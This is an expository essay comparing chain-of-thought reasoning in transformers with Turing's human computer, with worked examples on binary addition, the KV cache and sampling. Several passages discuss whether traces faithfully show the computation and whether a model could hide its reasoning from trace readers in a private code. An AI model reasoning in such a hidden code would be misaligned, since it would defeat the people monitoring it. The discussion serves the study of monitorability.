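# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning in language models is serial symbol manipulation

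## Turing's human computer and a model that writes out its steps

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Before answering a hard question, a current model usually works through it at length in writing. It breaks the problem up, computes intermediate results, checks them and sometimes starts again. This working, called the model's chain of thought or trace, makes models better at mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps. It looks much like what a person does with pencil and paper.

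That resemblance has an exact form, because a mathematician once worked out what a person with pencil and paper can do. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, wanted to show that no general method can decide whether a given formula of logic is provable, a problem that David Hilbert had posed. To prove that no method exists, he needed a definition wide enough to take in every possible method. He got it by considering a human computer, which in 1936 meant a clerk who calculates by fixed rules, and asking what such a clerk can do in a single step. The abstract device that came out of the analysis is the Turing machine. (Some logicians, Wilfried Sieg among them, write "computor" for the person, to keep him apart from the electronic kind.)

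If a model writing out its steps works as Turing's clerk does, then its reasoning is serial symbol manipulation, meaning that it performs one discrete operation after another on written marks. Anyone who reads the marks can then follow the calculation.

### What the clerk can do in one step

In section 9 of the paper, Turing first simplifies the page a person calculates on. School arithmetic uses the page in two dimensions, but this is never necessary, so he replaces the page with a tape, a single row of squares that can each hold one symbol.

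Turing allows the clerk only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would differ by so little that the clerk could not tell them apart. He makes this precise in a footnote, where he treats a symbol as the region of a unit square covered by printer's ink. The distance between two symbols depends on how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The symbols then form what Turing calls a conditionally compact space, which means that any infinite collection of them has members as close together as one likes. The restriction matters little, since a sequence of symbols can always replace a new single one, as digits do for numbers.

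But a reader can take in only a short sequence at a glance. The number 17 and most words are short enough, but nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. So there is a bound, B, on how many squares the clerk can observe at one moment, and to see more, he has to look again. His "states of mind" are finite in number, as the symbols are, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that he would confuse them. This limit also loses little, because a clerk who needs a more complicated state of mind can write more on the tape instead. Turing later replaces the state of mind altogether with a written note of instructions.

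Turing divides the clerk's work into simple operations, "so elementary that it is not easy to imagine them further divided". Each operation changes at most one symbol, on a square the clerk is observing. The clerk can also shift his attention, but each newly observed square must lie within L squares of one he was observing just before, so that he recognises it without a search. Turing also lets the clerk recognise a few distant squares at once by single special marks, but not by long labels. He gives the example of numbered theorems. A reader spots the right number immediately in a paper of ordinary length, but in a very long one he might have to find Theorem 157767733443477 by comparing the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil, which takes many simple operations.

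The last condition is that the clerk's current state of mind and the observed symbols together determine the operation and the next state of mind. Symbols elsewhere on the tape have no influence until the clerk observes them, and no step is random.

Adding one to a binary number illustrates these conditions. The clerk begins at the last digit in a state called *carry*. If he sees 1 in this state, he writes 0 and enters a second state, *shift*, in which he moves one square to the left and returns to *carry*. If he sees 0 or a blank in *carry*, he writes 1 and stops. He gets from 1011 to 1100 in five operations: write 0, move, write 0, move, write 1. He never looks at more than one square at a time and needs only two states besides the stopped one, and the same instructions would work for a number a million digits long.

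All of these limits apply to the clerk rather than the paper. The tape has only finitely many marked squares at any moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains, but the clerk can always extend it. The rules are strictly finite, which Turing justified on the grounds that human memory is necessarily limited. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) also interprets the original argument as allowing any amount of pen and paper, then considers what a clerk could compute with only a feasible amount. The unlimited supply matters to the argument because it lets a finite mind carry out calculations of any length.

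Emil Post, working independently in the same year, gave nearly the same account of computation. Epstein and Carnielli (1989) print his description beside Turing's in *Turing and Post on Computability*. Post's worker stands in one box of an endless row. He can mark the box, erase the mark, step right or left, and determine whether the box is marked. Post was aiming at "psychological fidelity" as well as logical power. Both men started from what a person can do in a moment, and the similarity of their lists of basic operations is some evidence that the lists are not arbitrary.

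### Machines that act in many places at once

Sieg later condensed Turing's conditions into two, boundedness and locality. Boundedness sets fixed limits on how many symbolic configurations the computor can recognise immediately and how many internal states he can have. Locality means that he can change only what he is observing and can move his attention only a fixed distance at a time. These conditions don't depend on tapes and squares, so one can ask whether other kinds of calculator satisfy something like them.

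Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, asked this about machines in 1980. A clerk alters one symbol at a time because he has one pencil and a narrow span of attention. A machine has neither handicap, and Gandy could conceive of one that prints any number of symbols simultaneously. He therefore laid down four principles for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices, which Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, put in informal terms:

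1. One can describe the device by a set of states and an operation that carries each state to the next.
2. Each state is an assembly of parts, which may be assemblies in turn, and the complexity of this nesting has a finite bound.
3. The basic parts are of bounded size and come in a bounded number of types.
4. Causation is local: each part of the new state depends only on a bounded part of the old one.

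A device that satisfies all four principles is a Gandy machine. The fourth principle assumes that the parts of a device cannot be arbitrarily small and that no influence travels faster than light, so only a bounded neighbourhood can affect a given part in one step. Conway's Game of Life is a familiar example. Every cell in a grid is alive or dead, and all the cells update at once, each based on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can be any size, so no clerk could update all of it in one operation, even though updating each cell is as elementary as anything he does.

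Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute whatever such a machine can. Working in parallel can save time, but it doesn't let the machine compute any new functions. Copeland and Shagrir dispute his further claim that every discrete deterministic mechanical device obeys the four principles, and they describe idealised devices that do not. Gandy himself conceded that Newtonian mechanics allows exceptions to the fourth, since it permits rigid rods of any length. These cases depend on exotic physics and hardly bear on computers that anyone has built. Gandy's work is useful for thinking about language models because it shows that a process can be mechanical and discrete, with each part depending on only a little of what came before, without proceeding one symbol at a time. The layers of a neural network act on many numbers at once, so they may be closer to Gandy's machines than to Turing's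 human computer.

### How a transformer writes a trace

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Suppose someone asks such a model to add one to the binary number 1011. Software first cuts the question into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, commonly dozens of them.

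Attention comes first and moves information between positions in the text. From the vector at each position *i* the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position *i* with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

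where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Position *i* then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$. After this a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both operations add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and engineers call the running total the residual stream. From the vector at the last position, after the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is a forward pass.

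*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) writes the outcome of a pass as $p(s_{n+1} \mid s_1 \ldots s_n)$, the probability of the next symbol given all those so far. To get a longer text, a program outside the network picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The probability of a whole continuation of *k* tokens is the product of the single steps:

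$$p(s_{n+1} \ldots s_{n+k} \mid s_1 \ldots s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(s_{n+i} \mid s_1 \ldots s_{n+i-1})$$

The loop ends when the program picks a special token that marks the end of the text. A trace is the part of this output that comes before the final answer, and the network produces it in the same way as the rest of the output.

Randomness alone is a poor reason to reject the comparison with Turing's clerk, although picking tokens at random seems to break his rule that state and symbols determine each move. A program can always take the most probable token, and then the text so far determines the next step, apart from small numerical variations in the hardware. Turing also later allowed for machines that choose between operations at random. Copeland and Shagrir report that he called a machine only "apparently partially random" if something like the digits of π determined its choices, and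 the pseudo-random generators in ordinary software are of this sort. The probabilistic Turing machine, a theoretical version of a clerk who tosses coins, chooses between two tables of rules at every step. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) restates an earlier result that, for any such machine, a suitably built transformer with a chain of thought and random sampling gives each output with exactly the same probability.

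If the network processed the entire text again for every new token, it would repeat nearly all of its work. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values already computed stay the same as the text grows, and software stores them in the KV cache. In the standard design the cache only saves time, since it can be deleted and rebuilt from the tokens, but it takes up a lot of memory. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes a context (the text that a forward pass can read) of up to one million tokens. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. To make such long contexts practical, its attention layers merge the cached entries of neighbouring tokens into fewer, compressed ones. At one million tokens, its cache is 10% of the size of that of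 the developer's previous model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further large reduction. Despite these changes, the models are still transformers and still generate text by the loop above.

Inside the network, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down. The top layer's results can therefore reach the bottom layer only as a written token, which the loop feeds into the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must go through the trace at some point. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a model that writes *T* tokens sends the information through *T* forward passes in sequence, compared with a single pass for a model that answers at once.

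*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the model as a machine with three tapes: one for its weights, one for the text, and one as a workspace for the forward pass, which the machine wipes after each addition to the text. The weights correspond to the clerk's rules and the text to his paper. The paper presents this as only one possible mapping, and much of the computation is hidden in the workspace. Between one token and the next, the clerk would have performed one simple operation, whereas DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion parameters.

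### How training shapes the trace

Ordinary language models will write out steps if a user asks them to. Korbak and colleagues use "reasoning model" for a model whose developers have explicitly trained it to reason at length in its trace before it acts or answers. This difference affects what one can infer from the written steps.

The training of *DeepSeek-V4* is a recent example. The developers first trained the network to predict more than 32 trillion tokens. They then trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, first by imitation of good examples and then by reinforcement learning. Finally, they trained a single model to match the specialists' output probabilities. The reinforcement learning used a method called GRPO. In its basic form, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward, which is compared with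 the group's average. An update to the weights then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the earlier question about 1011, and five of them end in 1100. If the reward depends only on the answer, training reinforces every token in those five traces, including the step that works out the carry, any irrelevant remark, and any error that didn't affect the answer. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace in this respect with the activations, the numbers inside the network, because training supervises neither directly and shapes both only through their contribution to a highly rewarded answer.

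Developers also sometimes reward shorter traces, or traces in a certain style. Training the final answers to please human readers can change the trace too, because the same weights produce both. However, training on an enormous amount of human text in the first stage gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do, and Korbak and colleagues credit this tendency with keeping traces readable so far. They expect that much more reinforcement learning might erode it.

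A model can be deliberately trained to resemble Turing's clerk. *The Imitation Game* (2025) builds training traces by simulating Turing machines, so that every reasoning step corresponds to a state of the machine and includes the symbol it reads. The aim is for a model trained on these traces to solve longer problems than it has seen. A person designed this correspondence between steps and states, but theory and experiment are needed to find out whether one exists in an ordinary reasoning model, which has no such design.

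### Three questions in one

Whether chain-of-thought reasoning is serial symbol manipulation depends on three questions: whether the process is serial, whether it operates on symbols, and whether the trace shows the computation. For Turing's clerk, the answer to all three is yes. He takes his steps in order, and the steps act on symbols. His next move depends only on the symbols he observes and a state that he could write down, so a record of every symbol and state would contain the whole calculation. For a language model, the answers to the three questions can differ.

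A process is serial to the extent that each step needs the result of the one before. This has little to do with whether the process uses symbols. The Game of Life works on discrete symbols but changes them all at once. Conversely, latent reasoning models pass vectors from one step to the next without producing words in between, and this process can be strictly serial. Writing tokens in order does not show that the reasoning was serial either, because a person can work something out all at once and then write it down line by line.

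The tokens are discrete, but the network turns each one into a vector before doing anything else. The clerk's rule for *carry* applies to a 1 because it is a 1, whichever number it appears in and however often he has seen that number. A network might have learned an equally general rule, or it might respond to how closely a problem resembles those in its training data. Both possibilities would produce the same results on familiar problems.

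Whether the trace shows the computation matters most to people who read traces to supervise a model. A clerk could do a sum on a private pad, throw the pad away and then write out a textbook derivation. The derivation would be serial, symbolic and perhaps flawless, but it would not be how he got the answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which analyses language models as Turing machines with several tapes, allows that a model's trace may similarly misstate what caused the answer. It also allows that the trace's content may be wrong and that later computation may not use it.

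An answer depends causally on the trace if changing the trace changes the answer. A trace is faithful if it states the considerations and intermediate results that actually produced the answer. An answer can depend causally on a trace that isn't faithful, for instance if the model used the trace's words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is conceivable, though they see little sign of it in current models.

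A fairly direct test can show whether a model's answer causally depends on its trace. *Understanding LLM Failures* suggests taking one problem and comparing the model's immediate answer with its answers after four kinds of trace: its own, a correct one supplied by the experimenter, one with a minimal error, and an irrelevant one of the same length. If the irrelevant text helped as much as the real working, the benefit would come from the extra forward passes rather than the words. If a single altered digit reappeared in the answer, the model must have used that digit. Faithfulness is harder to test, because even when the answer plainly depends on the trace, the trace can omit something that decided the answer, such as a hint in the question.

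## Symbols and states: whether both are finite

Turing allowed his clerk finitely many symbols and finitely many states of mind. A language model meets both limits, since everything in a digital computer is finite. But Turing set these limits because the clerk must be able to tell one symbol or state from another, and we can't learn from counting whether that reason applies to a language model.

### How much fits in a token and in a vector

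Developers fix a model's vocabulary before they train it. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as its running example. Later vocabularies often exceed 100,000. Such a list is finite and its entries are discrete, so between forward passes the tokens meet Turing's condition and also satisfy his reason for it. In Pakniyat's algebra, each token starts as a row of zeros with a single 1 in its own place, so any two tokens are equally far apart. The network then multiplies the row by a table of learned numbers, after which the distances between tokens vary and some tokens are very close together.

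A choice among *N* equally likely items conveys $\log_2 N$ bits. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens is $2^{17}$, so a token carries at most 17 bits on average, and fewer if some tokens are more probable than others. If the vector that the network holds at one position in one layer consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers, it occupies 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,855 tokens could carry.

Both figures are upper limits, and actual text and vectors stay below them. According to *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a memory of *B* tokens holds at most $(B+1)\log_2|V|$ bits, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. By that formula, the paper's derived thresholds of 110 to 281 bits on its benchmark would fit into 7 to 17 tokens. But in its tests, plain-language versions of the memory used about twenty tokens for each component of the state. A compact code reduced this to about 10.5 tokens, but the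 model reading it decoded it less reliably.

For vectors, *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) counts only the differences that could matter. It compares the capacity of *n* tokens with that of *m* vectors:

$$C_{\text{text}}(n) = n \log_2 |V| \qquad C_{\text{latent}}(m) = m \, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that have any effect, and *B* is now the number of distinguishable values on each. The formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. If only two values were distinguishable on each of the 4,096 coordinates, the vector would still hold 4,096 bits, or about as much as 241 tokens. It would hold the same amount as a single token only if just seventeen of these two-valued coordinates had any effect.

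*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure how much information a vector carries. The researchers ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, collected the vectors at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and so on up to the 1,024th token, and trained a second network to turn them into binary codes whose entropy they could calculate. In any given layer, the entropy rose as more text came before the token, then levelled off. This suggests that a layer has a limited capacity that doesn't depend on the storage format. The estimate depends on how well the binary codes represent the vectors, but it is a good reason not to assume that a vector conveys 65,536 bits of information.

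### Finite by rounding

A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, so a vector of 4,096 of them has at most $2^{65536}$ possible settings. That number has nearly 20,000 digits but is finite, so the internal vectors technically satisfy Turing's condition.

His reason for the condition does not apply to a network's vectors. The clerk sorts what he sees into kinds. Any blot of ink near enough to a 1 counts as a 1, and the rule for 1 then applies in full. There are finitely many symbols because he can reliably tell only finitely many kinds apart. A network's vectors are finite in number only because the hardware rounds them. In a common sixteen-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. Two vectors that differ by that much in one coordinate are different members of the finite set, yet the layers above will usually treat them almost alike, because they multiply and add the numbers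 without first sorting the vectors into kinds. Finer rounding would make the set vastly larger and leave the model's behaviour much as before, whereas a clerk could not work with vastly more symbols, each closer to its neighbours.

At the level of bits, Turing's condition and his reason for it both hold, because the hardware's circuits sort every voltage into one of two kinds, 0 or 1. The same is true of a computer that simulates the weather, and nobody concludes that the weather manipulates symbols. The point about bits shows only that a Turing machine can carry out the network's arithmetic, which was never in doubt.

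A vector can also serve as a symbol if it is designed to. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) likens the tokens of a trace to variables that store a program's intermediate results. It replaces some of these tokens with vectors that use ten coordinates for each decimal digit, with one coordinate set to 1 and the rest to 0. A two-digit number takes twenty coordinates, which have only a hundred valid settings, all clearly separate. An ordinary network's vectors are not guaranteed to fall into separate kinds like these.

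*On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows that a recurrent network, an older design that carries one vector forward from word to word, can imitate any probabilistic Turing machine. The network stores a whole stack of symbols as a single fraction, with one symbol per digit. Two stacks that differ only in their hundredth entry therefore differ only in the hundredth digit, and since a stack can grow without limit, so must the precision. The network has infinitely many states, some of them arbitrarily close together, which is what Turing excluded. Nowak and colleagues call such assumptions unrealistic because working models use numbers of fixed precision. Their transformer construction needs much less precision, which grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, but it too has no fixed limit.

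### The clerk who forgets everything

In a variant of his main argument, Turing replaces states of mind with written notes. A clerk can always stop work, forget all about it and resume later, provided he leaves a note, in some standard form, explaining how to continue. Turing then supposes that the clerk never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note must enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. The symbols on the tape, followed by a separating mark and the note, make up what Turing calls the state formula. Each state formula determines the next, so a machine that can write out the succession of formulas can do the clerk's job.

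In the sum from the previous section, the clerk adding one to 1011 starts with the note *carry, fourth digit*. He changes the last 1 to 0, which leaves 1010 on the tape, and writes the note *shift, fourth digit*. At his next sitting he just moves to the third digit and writes *carry, third digit*. He needs to remember only the fixed rules between sittings.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe a reasoning model in strikingly similar terms. They imagine a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds her memory resets to what it was when she first came in. Within each interval she can read the board and add one word, and this continues until she has written the solution. The words correspond to tokens, and the ten seconds correspond to the limited work of a single forward pass. Formally, $S_0$ is the user's input, $\mathcal{M}$ is the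 model treated as a function from a text to one new token, and

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means that the new token goes on the end. The trace is then a state in the computing sense, meaning the information that one cycle hands to the next so that the process can continue.

The person at the whiteboard has more freedom than Turing's clerk in one way and less in another. She can do ten seconds of mental arithmetic before she writes anything, and she can write in a private shorthand, whereas the clerk does one elementary operation and leaves a note in standard form. On the other hand, he can throw away an old note and alter the tape, while she can only add. Levy and colleagues base two claims on her freedom, and they illustrate both with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that counts, among other things, the ways to arrange *n* pairs of brackets correctly. Each number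 depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i \, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

A function that receives the numbers so far and appends the next one will produce 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42.

Levy and colleagues first claim that a state need not record the computation. The last step works out 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, and none of these products appears in the sequence. A different function could write the same numbers by computing each Catalan number from the previous one alone, using $C_{n+1} = C_n(4n+2)/(n+2)$. Its last step would multiply 14 by 3. Levy and colleagues also imagine a function that computes two numbers at each call and writes only the second, which leaves out half the sequence but still gives the right answer.

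This claim is sound as far as it goes, but they overstate the contrast between a state and a log. They argue that a log records what happened, while a state holds what the process needs to continue. But since the rule above only appends, the final text contains every earlier state as a prefix, and in that sense it is a complete log of states. It omits only what happened between them. The clerk's successive state formulas have the same gap, but it is harmless because each of his steps is so small that anyone who knows his rules can see what he did. A step in the Catalan sequence involves up to nine arithmetic operations that the text doesn't show, and a forward pass involves billions, so the claim depends on how much happens in one step.

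The second claim is that the tokens need not function as a reader would understand them. Suppose the Catalan function subtracts ten from each number it receives, computes as before, and adds ten to the result. Its trace runs 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it subtracts ten from the last number to report 42. A reader would take the trace for nonsense or some other sequence. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise encode something other than a change of mind.

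This second possibility is less damaging to the comparison with Turing than it looks, because a private code is still made of symbols. Turing himself recoded his machines for the universal machine, writing a blank as D, the figure 0 as DC and the figure 1 as DCC, and the computation still worked. The clerk's rules apply to the shapes of the marks, whatever anyone takes them to mean. If a model used a shifted code consistently, its reasoning could still be entirely symbol manipulation, even though it would not inform the people who read it.

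The example also proves only that such a code is possible. Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant traces still answered correctly, which shows that what a trace means can differ from how the model uses it. They also present the opposing case and leave the question open. Training on huge amounts of ordinary language may incline a model to store its intermediate results in words with their normal meanings, since any elaborate code would go against the training data or require extra computation.

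### What the cache holds and the text does not

On the whiteboard account, only the tokens carry information from one cycle to the next. *Tyler* (2026), which proposes a method of latent reasoning, makes the stronger claim that in standard decoding, a reasoning state has to pass through a token before it can influence anything later.

The KV cache is the obvious candidate for an exception because it persists from one pass to the next. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains that the cache has entries for every layer. In GPT-2-small, that is 18,432 numbers per token (12 layers, each with a key and a value of 768 numbers), while the token itself carries less than 16 bits.

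Pakniyat proves that the cache is a state in the strict sense of control theory. If $X_n$ is the cache after *n* tokens and *w* is the next token, then

$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w)$$

and $X_n$ and *w* together also determine the probabilities of the token after that. The model can therefore continue from the cache without the earlier text. But since the network can rebuild the cache from the tokens, as Levy and colleagues point out, the cache adds no information to the text.

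The cache can hold results that the text never states. Suppose a middle layer works out how far the carry will travel while the network processes the end of the question about 1011, and the first token of the reply is "Let". The reply has not mentioned the carry, but the result is in the cache, and higher layers can attend to it from every later position. Experiments with filler tokens suggest that models can learn to use intermediate results at positions where the text is only dots. The strong claim in *Tyler* is therefore overstated, since an unwritten result can influence later tokens.

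A model cannot build a long chain of results, each depending on the last, without writing any of them down. Information never moves from later layers back to earlier ones, so the chain can run for at most a few dozen steps before the model has to write a token.

That limit also explains why recomputing the cache is different from recomputing the trace. A single pass over the text rebuilds the cache, with all positions processed in parallel, but rebuilding a thousand-token trace from the question takes a thousand passes, one after another. If the program always takes the most probable token, the question determines the whole trace, so the trace adds no information to the question, just as the cache adds none to the text. But the trace still carries state, because its tokens are the only carrier of results that a single pass could not recover. Levy and colleagues need no more than this for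 their main argument. Their whiteboard analogy needs a small correction, though. When the person comes back and rereads the board, she has exactly the same thoughts at each word as she had before, including those she never wrote down.

This assumes that the full text is kept. If a program drops the oldest tokens but keeps the cached vectors of later ones, those vectors still reflect the missing text and can't be recomputed from what remains, so the cache holds state that the remaining text does not determine. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (2026) notes a trend among systems that reuse caches, in which the stored vectors become progressively decoupled from the retained text.

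### How many states there are

If the text is the state and the program discards whatever exceeds the context window, the number of states is finite. GPT-2-small has a window of 1,024 tokens, so it has about $10^{4814}$ possible contexts. Pakniyat shows that the model is then a finite-state Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current one. If the program always takes the most probable token and breaks ties by a fixed rule, the model must eventually repeat itself forever, because one of the finitely many contexts must recur, and everything after it then recurs too.

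Pakniyat thinks this explains the loops that models are known to fall into when they always take the most likely token. The explanation is weak because the proof allows $10^{4814}$ steps before the first repetition, while the familiar loops begin within a page or two. Something about the learned probabilities must produce them. With a bound this large, we also learn little about the comparison with Turing from finiteness alone. He wanted the clerk's states to be few and distinct enough that the clerk would not confuse them. Two contexts of a thousand tokens that differ in one word are distinct states of the chain, but whether the network responds to the difference depends on its training.

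### Chance

Turing's clerk must also meet what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* calls the determinacy condition, which requires that the state and symbol together determine what happens next. A machine that meets this condition is an automatic machine. Turing also mentions choice machines, which at some points must wait for an outside operator to make an arbitrary choice, but he sets them aside for the rest of the paper. Where a choice machine would be the natural way to find all the provable formulas of a logic, he instead uses an automatic machine that tries every possible sequence of choices in turn.

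A language model that samples its tokens is closer to the choice machine, with a random number generator as the operator. The network gives each token *j* a score $z_j$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice of token is. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one and the process becomes deterministic. At higher temperatures, the same text can continue in many ways.

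Nowak and colleagues conclude that the usual comparison between language models and Turing machines is a category error. In the theory of computation, a Turing machine typically accepts or rejects a string according to whether it belongs to some set, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every string. Earlier proofs that transformers can simulate Turing machines also let the model write extra symbols to keep track of the machine's configuration, so strictly speaking the model's output was not the machine's output.

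Their remedy treats those extra symbols as the chain of thought. A simple function $\phi$ deletes the working and leaves the answer, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all the texts that lead to it:

$$p(y) = \sum_{x \in \phi^{-1}(y)} p'(x)$$

where $p'(x)$ is the probability of the full text *x*, working included. Suppose a model asked to add one to 1011 writes one of three traces, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first two end in 1100 and the third in 1010, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.7, and no single trace accounts for that figure.

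A trace can record the outcomes of random choices, which someone following a deterministic procedure never needs to do. In the constructions of Nowak and colleagues, the model randomly selects the imitated machine's next state and writes it down so that later passes can continue from it. The state has to be written down because the same visible output could have come from several branches, and the outcome of a random choice is the only thing the network cannot recompute. With a chain of thought, recurrent networks of fixed precision can provably represent every distribution that a probabilistic finite-state machine can produce, but without one they can represent only the distributions that the deterministic machines of this type produce.

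The category error is less serious than it sounds. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) turns a generating model into one that decides whether a string belongs to a language by reserving one token to mean acceptance. A model used to answer yes-or-no questions already works much like this. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) examines which theorems about deciding also hold for generating, and most of those it considers do. For example, a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other cannot tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, either as a decider or as a language model.

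With ordinary attention and fixed precision, a transformer that generates symbol by symbol can define some sets of strings that it cannot recognise with one yes-or-no answer at the end, because generating lets it check the string at every position. Two kinds of machine that are equally powerful when they output only yes or no can also differ in power when they output probabilities. A theorem about Turing machines and transformers therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a model that samples.

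Levy and colleagues note in a parenthesis that a model that samples its tokens is still a pure function if the random seed is treated as part of the input. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program draws a number between 0 and 1. It takes the first token if the number is below 0.6, the second if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the third if it is higher. A pseudo-random generator started from a given seed always produces the same numbers. If it yields 0.72 at this point, the program takes the second token every time, so the run is as determinate as anything the clerk does.

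But the generator has an internal state that advances with every draw and is not in the text. Unless the program can calculate each draw from the seed and the position in the text, the process is deterministic only if that state is tracked along with the tokens. A fixed seed also yields one string, not a distribution, and it does not make the model a device that decides membership, because someone still has to define what counts as acceptance. In the example above, the model was right in 70% of runs. With a fixed seed, it is either always right or always wrong about 1011, depending on the seed, which is unrelated to the sum.

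## Working space: how much a model can read and write at one step

Turing set a bound B on how many squares his clerk could observe at once, and a bound L on how far the clerk's attention could move before the next observation. A forward pass has no equivalent of L. In the standard design, each attention head compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens in the context window, so the first word of a long document is as accessible as the last. The only limit on how much the model can read at one step is the size of that window, which the developer sets. This size is finite and fixed, like B, but it serves a different purpose, since Turing introduced B so that the clerk could recognise the observed squares in a single simple act.

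Attention can also locate a token in a way that Turing ruled out. An attention head can pick out the one token whose position matches a many-digit number in a single operation, whereas the clerk has to compare long labels digit by digit. The resources the attention head needs for this grow with the length of the label.

Access to every token does not guarantee that every token has much influence. An attention head returns a weighted average, and Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single token's share shrinks as the text grows. If someone changes one token of a text of *n* tokens, other than the last, the output of a fixed transformer with *D* layers moves by at most

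$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{D-1}}{n}$$

where *C* depends only on the network. In a long enough text, any one token gets lost. But *C* can be enormous. Suppose the attention scores of two tokens can differ by 20. The favoured token then gets $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times the weight of any other, and even among a million tokens it would receive 99.8% of the attention. The theorem therefore matters for texts of unlimited length and probably much less inside present context windows.

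The model's writing is closer to the clerk's. The clerk changes one symbol per operation, and the model adds one token per pass. But unlike the clerk, who can change any square he is observing, the model can only add to the end of the text and can't erase. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) calls this the write-only limitation of chain of thought. Partial results stay in the context after they stop being useful, and if the model corrects a mistake, later passes read both the mistake and the correction.

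### Keeping a tape in a log

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, even though the machine overwrites squares on its tape and the transformer never erases a token. Each token records the state the machine enters at one step, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. The tape itself is not written out, so the transformer finds what a square now holds by looking up the last token that recorded a write to it.

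A machine can add one to 1011 as follows. The digits occupy squares 0 to 3, and square 4 is blank. The machine starts on square 0 in a state called *seek*, moves right until it reaches the blank, and steps back one square. It then carries as the clerk did, except that it writes and moves in a single step.

| Token | Square | Symbol read | Source of the symbol | Logged: new state, symbol written, move |
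|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | question | seek, 1, right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | question | seek, 0, right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | question | seek, 1, right |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | question | seek, 1, right |
| 5 | 4 | blank | nothing written | carry, blank, left |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | token 4 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | token 3 | carry, 0, left |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | token 2 | halt, 1, stay |

Only the last column appears in the trace. To produce token 6, one attention head combines the moves in the first five tokens, four to the right and one to the left, which puts the machine on square 3. Another head finds the latest token that wrote to square 3, which is token 4, and retrieves the 1 it wrote. The feed-forward network then applies the rule for reading 1 in *carry*. After token 8, the model looks up squares 0 to 3 in turn and writes out the answer. Squares 1, 2 and 3 now have two entries each in the log, and the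 model uses the later one, so the answer is 1100. Merrill and Sabharwal's machines have several tapes, and each token records what happens on all of them, but the procedure is the same.

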